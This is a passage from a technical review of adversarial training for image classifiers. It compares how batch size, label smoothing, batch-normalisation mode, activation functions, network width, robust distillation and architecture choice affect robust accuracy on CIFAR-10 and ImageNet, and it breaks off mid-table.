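| 128 | 53.58 | 53.58 | 56.60 | 56.60 |
| 256 | 52.20 | 52.52 | 52.90 | 56.09 |
| 512 | 50.69 | 53.36 | 50.17 | 55.49 |

Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 without changing the learning rate lowers robust accuracy by 2.89 points on ResNet-18 and 6.43 points on WRN-34-10. The wider network, WRN-34-10, leads by three points at batch size 128 but trails by half a point at 512, so a comparison made only at 512 would suggest that the extra width is useless. Scaling the learning rate restores a lead of 2.13 points. Clean accuracy again doesn't reveal the problem, because it rises slightly on both networks as the batch size grows.

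The best batch size also varies between studies. On WRN-28-10, Gowal and colleagues got their highest robust accuracy with batches of 512 images, 0.88 points above the result with batches of 128. They raised the learning rate less with batch size than Pang and colleagues did, using 0.2 rather than 0.4 for batches of 512.

Label smoothing carries over better between the two networks. It lowers the probability that training labels give to the correct class, for example to roughly 90% with smoothing of 0.1, and spreads the rest over the other classes. Smoothing of 0.2 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.69 points on ResNet-18 and 0.81 on WRN-34-10. Smoothing above 0.2 added almost nothing on ResNet-18 and slightly reduced the gain on WRN-34-10. Under PGD-10, however, WRN-34-10 kept improving up to 0.4, the highest value tested. Label smoothing is known to mask gradients, so AutoAttack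 is the better guide to how much to use.

Even this modest gain may not be reliable. Gowal and colleagues tried five smoothing values on WRN-28-10 and found no clear trend. Smoothing of 0.1 lowered robust accuracy by 0.54 points, and 0.2 raised it by 0.45.

### Batch normalisation during the attack

After rescaling each channel's values z by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, a batch normalisation layer applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learns:

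$$\hat z = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

An attack can run with batch normalization in train mode, which uses the current batch's mean and standard deviation, or in eval mode, which uses stored averages of those statistics. The finished network always runs in eval mode, so its predictions depend on which batches were used to compute the averages.

When a ten-step attack runs with the network in train mode, batch normalization updates its running averages ten times using partly altered images, then again using the finished adversarial examples during the weight update. If the attack runs in eval mode, only the finished examples affect the averages. Rice and colleagues ran the attack in train mode, while TRADES used eval mode.

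Pang and colleagues compared the two modes on six architectures. SENet-18 is a residual network that also learns how much weight to give each channel. GoogleNet applies filters of several sizes side by side, and DPN26 combines ResNet's skip connections with DenseNet's. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the change from train to eval mode in percentage points.

| Architecture | Clean, train | Clean, eval | Change | AA, train | AA, eval | Change |
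|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52 | 83.48 | +0.96 | 48.51 | 48.75 | +0.24 |
| SENet-18 | 82.20 | 84.11 | +1.91 | 48.72 | 48.95 | +0.23 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.38 | 86.33 | +0.95 | 51.58 | 51.24 | −0.34 |
| GoogleNet | 83.97 | 85.26 | +1.29 | 48.73 | 48.83 | +0.10 |
| DPN26 | 83.67 | 84.56 | +0.89 | 48.50 | 48.30 | −0.20 |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07 | 87.38 | +1.31 | 52.19 | 51.93 | −0.26 |

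Eval mode improves both clean and robust accuracy on ResNet-18, but on WRN-34-10 it raises clean accuracy by 1.31 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.26 points. Someone who had tested only one of these architectures would have missed the difference, and could have explained their result by how that architecture arranges its normalisation layers.

The changes in robust accuracy are probably too small to need such an explanation. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with TRADES five times at a budget of 8/255 and five times at 0.031, which is about 1% smaller. The standard deviations of robust accuracy under AutoAttack were 0.10 and 0.24 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.14 to 0.34 points, and none of the six changes is larger than 0.34. TRADES also gave inconsistent results on a single architecture, as switching WRN-34-10 to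 eval mode changed its robust accuracy by −0.03 points at 8/255 and by +1.13 at 0.031.

The gain in clean accuracy is much better supported. Gowal and colleagues found that clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.20 points over ten runs, so a gain of about one point on a single network would be weak evidence. But all six networks improved, which would have a probability of only 1 in 64 if the mode made no difference. Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode because of this gain and because it keeps the statistics of half-finished attacks out of the stored averages. They did not test VGG or MobileNet.

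### Smooth activation functions

The activation function is part of the architecture, so changing it directly tests whether the best training settings depend on architecture. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that the jump in ReLU's slope at zero weakens adversarial training because it gives poor gradients for the attack and the weight updates.

"Smooth Adversarial Training" trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a single-step attack from a random start and a budget of 4/255, then tested it with PGD-200. The network first kept ReLU for its predictions but used the slope of a smooth function, Softplus, to compute gradients during training. Using the smooth slope only for the attack raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 34.5%. Using it only for the weight updates gave 35.8%, and using it for both gave 36.9%. Replacing ReLU completely raised accuracy further,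 to 38.7% with the same Softplus and 42.3% with SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid curve. A smooth function that outputs zero for negative inputs, as ReLU does, reached 40.3%, so the gain does not require negative outputs.

SiLU also helped on larger networks, although by less on the largest. Its gain over ReLU was 9.3 points on ResNet-50, 6.6 on the deeper ResNet-152, and 4.9 on a network that was deeper and wider and used larger images. Xie and colleagues then trained EfficientNets, which use the same kind of inverted residual block as MobileNetV2. These became very robust with SiLU, but without matching ReLU versions we can't tell how much the activation contributed. For the final EfficientNet, the researchers also cut the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.00001 and changed several other settings, because the ResNet settings might not have suited it.

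The result held only partly for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Softplus raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points and GELU, another smooth function, raised it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. Training error was also higher, by 4.1 points with SiLU and 10.6 with ELU. These networks fit even the training images poorly, which points to unsuitable settings more than to overfitting.

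Pang and colleagues tested activation functions on ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD training. They had to change the weight decay for four of the functions because the usual value gave much worse results. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Activation | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.0005 | 82.80 | 54.30 |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | 82.52 | 53.58 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.0005 | 82.11 | 53.25 |
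| GELU | 0.0005 | 80.42 | 52.21 |
| ELU | 0.00005 | 82.17 | 52.08 |
| CELU | 0.00005 | 81.37 | 51.37 |
| SELU | 0.00005 | 78.88 | 49.53 |
| Tanh | 0.00005 | 80.13 | 49.12 |

Smoothness alone does not predict how activation functions rank. GELU is smooth but scored 1.37 points below ReLU with the same weight decay. Pang and colleagues suggest that networks trained on CIFAR-10 work better with activation functions that never go below zero, such as ReLU and Softplus.

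The last four rows can't isolate the effect of activation, because they differ from the ReLU row in both activation and weight decay. A fair comparison would include ReLU at a weight decay of 0.00005. On WRN-28-10, Gowal and colleagues found that ReLU did 1.46 points worse at 0.00005 than at 0.0005. ELU trails ReLU by almost the same amount here (1.50 points), so if ResNet-18 responds similarly, ELU may be no worse than ReLU at the same low weight decay. ELU may still be the worse choice overall if no other setting improves its result.

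The evidence that Softplus helps small networks more is cleaner because the other settings stay the same. With TRADES, a weight decay of 0.0005 and attacks in eval mode, Softplus raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.45 points on ResNet-18 and 0.08 on WRN-34-10, but lowered it by 0.18 on WRN-34-20. Pang and colleagues infer that smooth activations help most when a network has too little capacity. SiLU's smaller gains on the largest ImageNet networks are consistent with this.

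The best activation function is harder to predict. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005 throughout and found that SiLU beat ReLU by 0.60 points, Softplus and GELU made little difference, and ELU did 1.60 points worse. In earlier experiments by Xie and colleagues on ResNet-18, SiLU was one of the two harmful functions and Softplus was the best. Those experiments used single-step training, so the architecture is not the only possible reason for the reversal.

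*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) separates the effect of the activation function from that of weight decay by choosing a weight decay of 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005 for each function. Different functions did best with different values, generally the higher ones. Exempting the scale γ and shift β of the normalisation layers from weight decay was crucial for smooth functions. With more advanced adversarial training, SiLU then gave a meaningful improvement over ReLU. If Pang and colleagues applied weight decay to γ and β, that could explain why they had such trouble with ELU at 0.0005.

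Recent work looks at how sharply an activation function bends. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the sharpness *a* of Softplus and of a similarly adjustable SiLU:

$$\text{SiLU}_a(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-ax}}$$

An activation function's largest second derivative measures how sharply it bends. This value is a/4 for Softplus and a/2 for SiLU, where a is the parameter that adjusts the sharpness. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the value was between 4 and 10. It is only 0.5 for standard SiLU and was 2.5 for the Softplus used on ImageNet in 2020, so both may have bent too gently. According to the researchers, a gentle bend limits what the network can represent, while a very sharp one makes the loss change abruptly as the weights change.

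Yu and colleagues call this range "architecture-agnostic" because it held on ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10. Both are residual networks, and they trained each version only once. They also kept each training method's original settings, which may suit some bends better than others. *NERO-Net* (2026), which uses evolutionary search to design robust networks, criticises earlier studies of robust architecture for tending to examine a single family, usually residual networks.

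### How unchanged settings hide or inflate a gain

Suppose a researcher moves a method and its baseline to a new architecture and keeps the old settings. Each may lose some robust accuracy compared with what it could reach under its own best settings. If these losses are S_method and S_baseline, the measured gain is:

$$\text{gain}_{\text{old settings}} = \text{gain}_{\text{best settings}} + S_{\text{baseline}} - S_{\text{method}}$$

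A sound method looks weak if the old settings hurt it more than they hurt the baseline. For example, a weight decay of 0.0005 suits ReLU, so nearly all of the loss from using it is in ELU's result. Old settings can also exaggerate a method's gain. On WRN-34-10, if 0.0005 counts as the best weight decay for both methods, using 0.0002 lowers PGD-AT by 3.47 points and TRADES by 2.89. The gain from TRADES then appears to be 1.64 + 3.47 − 2.89 = 2.22 points, compared with 1.64 at 0.0005.

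This matters for CAT's MobileNet experiments, which used ResNet-18's weight decay against the advice of MobileNet's designers. All the MobileNet scores could therefore be too low, and CAT's gain over its baselines could be too low or too high, depending on whether the weight decay hurt CAT or the baselines more.

Retuning takes more compute, but some researchers do it. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) proposes a weight decay that adjusts itself during training. On CIFAR-100, it reports a considerable gain on various architectures over the best fixed value from a grid search, so a poorly chosen fixed value is unlikely to explain the gain. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) compared two methods that push images further from the boundaries between classes. They used VGG-16, tuned each model separately, and set aside 5,000 training images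 for validation. A comparable experiment on a ResNet would show whether the same parts of those methods matter there.

Settings still vary between papers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the same settings for all its main CIFAR-10 networks, with a weight decay of 0.0005 for both ordinary and adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains ResNet-18 with a weight decay of 0.0035. The two recipes differ less in how much each update shrinks the weights, because that amount is the learning rate times the weight decay. The 2025 work starts with a learning rate of 0.01, which gives an initial shrinkage of 0.000035 per update, and the 2026 work starts with 0.1, which gives 0.00005. Copying only the weight decay from one recipe into the other would change the shrinkage sevenfold.

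## Small and large networks: width, capacity and distillation

A network's size affects how robust it can become and which settings and methods suit it. On a 34-layer WideResNet, leaving the TRADES penalty weight at its usual value of 6 lowers robust accuracy by 0.20 points for the narrowest version and 2.25 points for the widest. Small networks can gain several points by learning from a robust teacher network. The same distillation method works best on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, but the other methods rank differently on the two networks.

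### Why robust classification needs more capacity

In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, PGD training left tiny networks predicting the same digit for every image. The smallest had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A network that always predicts the same digit is useless in practice, but no attack can change its prediction, which is correct for about a tenth of the images in a ten-class test set.

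A classifier with a single straight boundary shows why robustness is harder. It computes a score w·x + b and decides between two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of the score. To classify the image x correctly, it needs y(w·x + b) to be above zero. An attacker who can change every pixel value by ε can lower that quantity by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the classifier now needs:

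$$y\,(w\cdot x+b) > \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Even when a straight line can separate two sets of points, every such line may cut through the box of permitted changes around at least one point. A boundary that bends between the boxes can still separate them, but only a network with more capacity can represent it. In the experiments, wider networks did reach a lower adversarial loss after PGD training.

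A failed training run doesn't prove that a small network is incapable of robust classification. According to *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), small networks often have robust solutions that training with a constant perturbation budget fails to find, and raising the budget gradually can help. Pruning, which removes most of the weights from a large trained network, can also produce small, robust networks. In *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2021) tested a WRN-28-4 whose robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 57.23% before pruning and 54.18% after it lost 95% of its weights, leaving fewer than 300,000.

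### Wider networks are more accurate but less stable

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and no permitted change alters the prediction. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, measured these two conditions separately. They call the second one perturbation stability, meaning the share of test images whose predicted label, right or wrong, stays the same under attack. In their version of the training loss, a weight λ sets how much stability counts:

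$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

With λ = 1, this is PGD-AT. Replacing the difference in brackets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives TRADES, which originally used λ = 6.

Wu and colleagues trained WRN-34 networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at one, five and ten times the basic width. They tried six values of λ and ran each experiment three times. The table gives results under PGD-20, in per cent, first with λ = 6 and then with the best λ for each width.

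| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78 | 71.92 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59 | 72.00 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |

At λ = 6, the widest network's clean accuracy is 8.64 percentage points higher than the narrowest's, but its stability, the share of images on which the attack doesn't change the prediction, is 2.08 points lower. Much of the narrowest network's stability is worthless because it comes from images the network misclassifies even without the attack. Its predictions are stable on 69.33% of the images but stable and correct on only 47.81%, so it gives the same wrong answer with and without the attack on 21.52%, compared with 13% for the widest network.

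At λ = 6, doubling the width from five to ten lowers robust accuracy by 0.27 points, which is within the variation between runs. With the best λ for each width, the wider network leads by 0.82 points.

The best values of λ are less certain than they look in the table, because several values often gave similar results. At width 5, values from 9 to 21 all gave between 55.31% and 55.61%. The gap between the results at λ = 6 and at the best λ grows more clearly with width, from 0.20 points to 1.16 and then 2.25. PGD-AT also needed a larger λ on wider networks, and its best values were 1.25, 1.75 and 2 (the highest tried).

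Wu and colleagues explain the drop in stability through the Lipschitz constant, a limit L on how fast the loss can change as the pixels change. An attack with a budget of ε can therefore raise the loss by at most εL. For a fully connected network of width m and depth H whose weights stay close to their random starting values, they prove that the gradient with respect to the input is very likely to be at most of order √(mH). This limit grows with the square root of the width, but the actual gradient may not, and the proof doesn't cover convolutional networks. Their measurements give more direct evidence, because wider WideResNets generally had larger gradients during training.

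Raising λ helps less under attacks other than PGD. When Wu and colleagues tested the widest network with four attacks, raising λ from 6 to 18 gained 2.06 points under PGD, 1.38 under FAB, 0.55 under CW and 0.40 under Square Attack. The pattern was also weaker on DenseNet. Under PGD, a narrow version did best with λ = 6 and a wide one with λ = 12, but the wide one gained only 0.34 points from the higher value.

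### Adjusting the penalty without a full search

Trying all six values of λ on the widest network took 192 GPU hours. Wu and colleagues' cheaper method, width adjusted regularization (WAR), starts by tuning λ on a very thin network. It records the final ratio ζ between that network's clean loss and its robustness term, then adjusts λ while training the wide network to keep the ratio close to ζ:

$$\lambda_t=\max\big(\lambda_{t-1}+0.1\,(\zeta-\ell_{\text{clean}}/\ell_{\text{robust}}),\;0\big)$$

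If the robustness term is too large, the ratio falls below ζ and λ rises. On the widest network, λ ended at 16.43 and robust accuracy reached 56.46%, about the same as with the full search. Training and tuning together took 50 GPU hours. A replication that kept the thin network's λ of 6 would have scored 54.18%.

Under AutoAttack, the WAR network had a robust accuracy of 54.73%, compared with a published 53.08% for TRADES on the same architecture. Wu and colleagues also cut the learning rate more gradually than usual, which may explain part of the gain. The result still weakens the case for CAT, because TRADES with a penalty adjusted for width does better than the 54.20% that CAT's better network reached on WRN-34-10. CAT might also benefit from a heavier penalty, since one of its two networks uses TRADES.

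### How a small network learns from a robust teacher

In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the predictions of a trained "teacher", which is usually larger. Micah Goldblum, Liam Fowl and colleagues adapted this to adversarial training in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (ARD). Writing S for the student and T for the teacher, the loss for one image is:

$$\alpha\,t^2\,D_{KL}\big(S^t(x'),\,T^t(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(S^t(x),\,y\big)$$

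Here x′ is an adversarial example made against the student. The student learns to give x′ the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image. The temperature t divides the logits, which makes the probabilities more even. The researchers normally set α to 1, so the correct label y is used only to make the attack. Since the teacher processes only clean images, its predictions can be computed and stored in advance. Training a MobileNetV2 took about 41 hours with either ARD or PGD-AT.

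Training a student to copy a robust teacher on clean images alone is a much less reliable way to transfer robustness than adversarially robust distillation (ARD). A WRN-34-10 teacher had 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Its MobileNetV2 student reached 21.69% when trained on clean images alone and 50.42% with ARD, while the same student network trained with PGD-AT and no teacher reached 46.90%.

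Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed the correct labels from the student's training altogether. Their method, RSLAD, uses the teacher's predictions on clean images both to train the student and to make the attack:

$$(1-\alpha)\,D_{KL}\big(S(x),T(x)\big)+\alpha\,D_{KL}\big(S(x'),T(x)\big),\qquad x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{KL}\big(S(x'),T(x)\big)$$

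The predictions of an adversarially trained teacher are called "robust soft labels", and the teacher's robustness matters as well as the labels' softness. A ResNet-18 student trained with them had 51.49% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.88% with ordinary label smoothing and 42.87% with the predictions of a teacher trained without adversarial training.

### Gains for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2

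Zi and colleagues compared RSLAD with ARD and another distillation method, IAD, which relies less on the teacher for attacked images the teacher is likely to get wrong. The CIFAR-10 teacher was a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, in per cent, with gains over PGD-AT in percentage points.

| Training method | ResNet-18 | Gain | MobileNetV2 | Gain |
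|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 45.83 | | 46.32 | |
| TRADES | 49.23 | 3.40 | 47.17 | 0.85 |
| ARD | 49.19 | 3.36 | 48.34 | 2.02 |
| IAD | 49.10 | 3.27 | 48.40 | 2.08 |
| RSLAD | 51.49 | 5.66 | 50.17 | 3.85 |

RSLAD ranks first and PGD-AT last for both students. TRADES ranks second on ResNet-18, where it is effectively tied with ARD and IAD, but fourth on MobileNetV2, where it trails both by more than a point. TRADES could therefore match ARD on ResNet-18 without a teacher, but ARD would be clearly better on MobileNetV2.

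Which student benefits more from RSLAD depends on the baseline. Its gain over PGD-AT is larger on ResNet-18, but its gain over TRADES is larger on MobileNetV2 (3.00 points, compared with 2.26 on ResNet-18). The PGD-AT baseline on ResNet-18 is weak. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% with PGD-AT on that architecture, and measured against their result, RSLAD's gain would fall from 5.66 points to 2.98.

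RSLAD also trained for longer than the other methods, with 300 epochs against 200 for ARD and IAD and 100 for PGD-AT and TRADES. When Zi and colleagues trained every method for 300 epochs on ResNet-18, RSLAD's lead over the strongest competitor, ARD at 49.70%, shrank to 1.79 points. They did not repeat this check on MobileNetV2.

On CIFAR-100, RSLAD again came first on both students, but its gains were smaller on MobileNetV2. It beat PGD-AT by 4.91 points on ResNet-18 and 1.41 on MobileNetV2, and the next-best method by 1.05 and 0.38 points, respectively. TRADES beat PGD-AT by 2.15 points on ResNet-18 but scored 0.55 points lower than it on MobileNetV2.

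Earlier ARD experiments, in which each architecture learned from a copy of itself, showed an even larger contrast. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose by 6.75 points on ResNet-18 (from 44.46% to 51.21%) but by only 1.05 points on MobileNetV2 (from 46.90% to 47.95%). Robust overfitting may have exaggerated the difference. Training ran for 200 epochs, and MobileNetV2 barely overfits, so if the researchers used the final checkpoints, overfitting had probably lowered the ResNet-18 baseline by several points but not the MobileNetV2 baseline.

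### The most robust teacher is not always the best

Zi and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 students with six different teachers. The table gives the robust accuracy of each teacher and its student under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23 | 50.75 |
| ResNet-34 | 50.46 | 50.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47 | 50.80 |
| WRN-34-10 | 53.08 | 51.49 |
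| WRN-34-20 | 56.86 | 50.49 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.20 | 50.27 |

The student did best with the WRN-34-10 teacher and slightly worse with the two larger and more robust teachers. Zi and colleagues suggest that a very complex teacher is too hard for a small student to copy. But the two largest teachers came from another research group with its own training recipe, so size may not be the reason. A ResNet-18 teacher produced a student 1.52 points more robust than the teacher, so much of RSLAD's advantage over TRADES on ResNet-18 doesn't require a larger network.

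It is still unclear whether the best teacher depends on the student, because Zi and colleagues compared teachers only for ResNet-18 students. In the ARD experiments, MobileNetV2 students had 47.95% robust accuracy under PGD-20 with a MobileNetV2 teacher, 50.22% with a ResNet-18 teacher and 50.42% with a WRN-34-10 teacher. MobileNetV2 seems to benefit more from a teacher with a different architecture than from one with its own, but there is no matching comparison for ResNet-18 students trained with ARD.

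*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tests ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10 with two teachers, chosen because they were very robust but gave poor results with existing distillation methods. With ARD, the ResNet-18 students reached 41.66% and 40.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the MobileNetV2 students reached 41.24% and 41.47%. The ranking of the teachers reverses between the two architectures, but the 0.23-point difference on MobileNetV2 is too small to mean much.

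The choice of teacher affected the ranking of methods more. On ResNet-18, RSLAD led ARD by 2.76 points with one teacher and trailed it by 0.22 with the other. All four students were less robust than the PGD-AT network that Zi and colleagues trained without a teacher. The new method, which weights training images individually, raised robust accuracy to 50.14% and 49.72%. Distillation results therefore need to be repeated with other teachers as well as other students.

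In 2026, *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* combined the teacher's predictions on images altered to attack the student with its predictions on images altered to suit the teacher. This produced gains of up to 0.72 points, but changing the teacher shifted RSLAD's lead over ARD by more than that.

### Depthwise separable convolutions

Comparing MobileNets with ResNets can't separate the effect of depthwise separable convolutions from that of small size. Dbouk and Shanbhag came closer to separating the two by building a ResNet-18 with depthwise separable convolutions and adversarially training it from scratch. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-100.

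| Network | Convolutions | Size (MB) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 42.6 | 82.41 | 51.55 |
| ResNet-18 | depthwise separable | 5.5 | 80.12 | 48.52 |
| ResNet-20 | ordinary | 6.4 | 74.82 | 47.00 |
| MobileNet V1 | depthwise separable | 12.3 | 79.92 | 49.08 |
| MobileNetV2 | depthwise separable | 8.5 | 79.59 | 48.55 |
| VGG-16 | ordinary | 56.2 | 77.49 | 48.92 |

Changing the convolutions lowered ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 3.03 points, but it also made the network almost eight times smaller. ResNet-20 has ordinary convolutions and is slightly larger than the converted ResNet-18, yet its robust accuracy is 1.52 points lower and its clean accuracy 5.30 points lower. The 3.03-point loss is therefore more likely due to the smaller size than to the type of convolution, although the comparison isn't exact because the two networks also differ in depth and width.

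Size doesn't fully explain robust accuracy either. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but its robust accuracy is about the same as that of MobileNet V1, which is less than a quarter of its size.

With only one 3 by 3 filter per input channel, a depthwise separable layer cannot give two outputs different spatial patterns from the same channel, as an ordinary layer can. Dbouk and Shanbhag's generalised version (GDWS) allows several filters per input channel, and nine are enough to reproduce any ordinary 3 by 3 layer exactly. For C input channels, M outputs, K by K filters and G depthwise filters in total, its cost relative to an ordinary layer is:

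$$\frac{G\,(K^2+M)}{C\,K^2M}$$

With 512 input and output channels, using four filters per channel takes 45% of the operations of an ordinary layer. Using nine filters per channel takes slightly more operations than the ordinary layer, so the method saves computation only where fewer filters are enough. An algorithm gives more filters to the channels where approximation errors would affect the predictions most.

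Dbouk and Shanbhag applied GDWS, which splits a convolution into depthwise and pointwise steps, to trained networks without any further training. ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell from 51.55% to 50.98%, while its speed on a small embedded computer rose from 28 to 104 images per second. The converted network is still 29.1 MB, much larger than a MobileNet. Splitting convolutions this way can thus preserve robustness that a network already has, provided there are enough filters. The researchers leave open how well such a network would learn robustness from scratch.

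These experiments also do not show whether the type of convolution changes how much a training method helps. Training both versions of ResNet-18 with PGD-AT, TRADES and RSLAD would test this more directly than comparing ResNet-18 with MobileNetV2, because the block layout would stay the same.

### Many small networks from one training run

Distilling a separate student for every device takes a lot of computation. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) instead trains one large network that contains many smaller ones. In the ResNet version, users can choose a student by setting its number of layers, the width of its blocks and how far each block expands its channels, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations. The MobileNet version varies the size of the filters instead of the width of the blocks. All the students share weights with the full network, which is also their teacher.

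ProARD first trains the full network with TRADES. It then trains sampled students with RSLAD's loss, varying only the width (or filter size) at first, then the depth as well, and finally the expansion. Sampling students of every size at random from the beginning left even the most accurate one about 13% less accurate than a separately trained ResNet-50. ProARD improved accuracy by 13% and robustness by 14% over random sampling, so much of its gain recovers what random sampling lost.

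To choose a student for a particular device, Mousavi and colleagues measure the accuracy and robustness of 2,000 sampled students and train a second network to predict both for the rest. Its predictions are typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. This lets the researchers compare far more architectures than they could train individually. However, the predictions apply to students that share weights, and the rankings might change if each student were trained separately with its own settings.

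## Comparisons of many architectures, from small convolutional cells to transformers

Each experiment so far compared only a few networks. Surveys of dozens or thousands of architectures can show more about how robust accuracy depends on design. However, they usually train every network with the same settings, and their rankings depend on those settings and on the attack. One CIFAR-10 survey ranks ResNet second of 20 architectures under AutoAttack, but eighteenth when the attacker can also make two other kinds of change. On ImageNet, a nine-point gap between a ResNet and a transformer disappears when the ResNet uses the transformer's activation function.

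### 6,466 small networks with one training recipe

In neural architecture search, a program looks for good network designs. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, built NAS-RobBench-201, a benchmark for such programs. Each network in it repeats a small cell of four nodes joined by six edges. Each edge carries a 3 by 3 convolution, a 1 by 1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or nothing. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, but many are equivalent, which leaves 6,466 different networks. The researchers trained all of them with seven-step PGD at 8/255 on three datasets, three times each, which took about 107,000 GPU hours.

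The most robust architecture on CIFAR-10 reached 48.2% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. Wu and colleagues report a range of roughly 40% to 70% under FGSM. That range must be for their smaller test budget of 3/255, because the best architecture reaches 69.8% at that budget and only 53.7% at 8/255. The 30-point spread is far larger than the gain from CAT or ReBAT, but it includes cells that few engineers would choose, such as those with several empty edges.

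To compare two rankings of the same networks, the researchers used Spearman's coefficient. If there are no ties, it is:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of networks and d_i is the difference between network i's places in the two rankings. Like Kendall's coefficient, this coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255, it was 0.985. In a list this long, that corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) difference of about 320 places, so the order of the best hundred networks could still change completely. The agreement was weaker near the top of the ranking than near the bottom.

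Choosing an architecture by clean accuracy still sacrifices very little robustness. Wu and colleagues ran a local search, which tries small changes to good designs it has already found, and let it look up 150 networks. The networks it found averaged 47.8% accuracy under PGD when it searched by clean accuracy and 48.1% when it searched by PGD accuracy. The best network in the benchmark reached 48.2%. Clean accuracy is therefore a good guide for choosing an architecture within this set, although Pang and colleagues found it a poor guide for choosing weight decay.

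Robustness after ordinary training predicts robustness after adversarial training much less well than clean accuracy does. An earlier benchmark by Jung and colleagues (2023) tested the same architectures without adversarial training. Clean accuracy in that benchmark had a correlation of 0.970 with PGD accuracy after adversarial training, but PGD accuracy in that benchmark had a correlation of only 0.382. This is probably because PGD at 8/255 leaves ordinarily trained networks with almost no correct answers, so their ranking is mostly noise.

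The networks ranked similarly by average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 120-class version of ImageNet with 16 by 16 pixel images. The researchers suggest searching on a small dataset to find a robust architecture for a larger one. On CIFAR-10, the ten best networks had 3 by 3 convolutions on most edges and usually a skip connection on the fourth edge. Since 3 by 3 convolutions also add parameters, greater capacity may explain much of these networks' advantage.

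These results cover a narrow range of designs. All the networks share the same outer structure, and none has depthwise convolutions or transformer attention layers. All were also trained with a weight decay of 0.0001, which lowered WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack by more than five points in experiments by Pang and colleagues. Some architectures may rank low here because that value suits them badly.

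### Twenty architectures change places when the attack changes

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, compared a much wider range of designs by adversarially training 20 architectures, including VGG, several residual networks and many transformers. In a vision transformer (ViT), attention layers set how much each image patch draws on every other patch. Some of the 20 networks combine attention with convolutions.

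The researchers trained all 20 networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with the same settings. They used the AdamW optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, and AutoAugment, which automatically varies the training images. The training attack was PGD with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They then tested the networks with ℓ∞ attacks and with two kinds of attack not used in training, ℓ2 and ℓ1. An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the changes to all pixel values, so it can alter a few pixels a lot.

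The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for nine of the architectures. In the last column, an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The numbers in brackets are ranks among all 20.

| Architecture | AA, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet | 45.81 (1) | 18.60 | 16.46 | 15.11 (16) |
| ResNet | 45.40 (2) | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 (18) |
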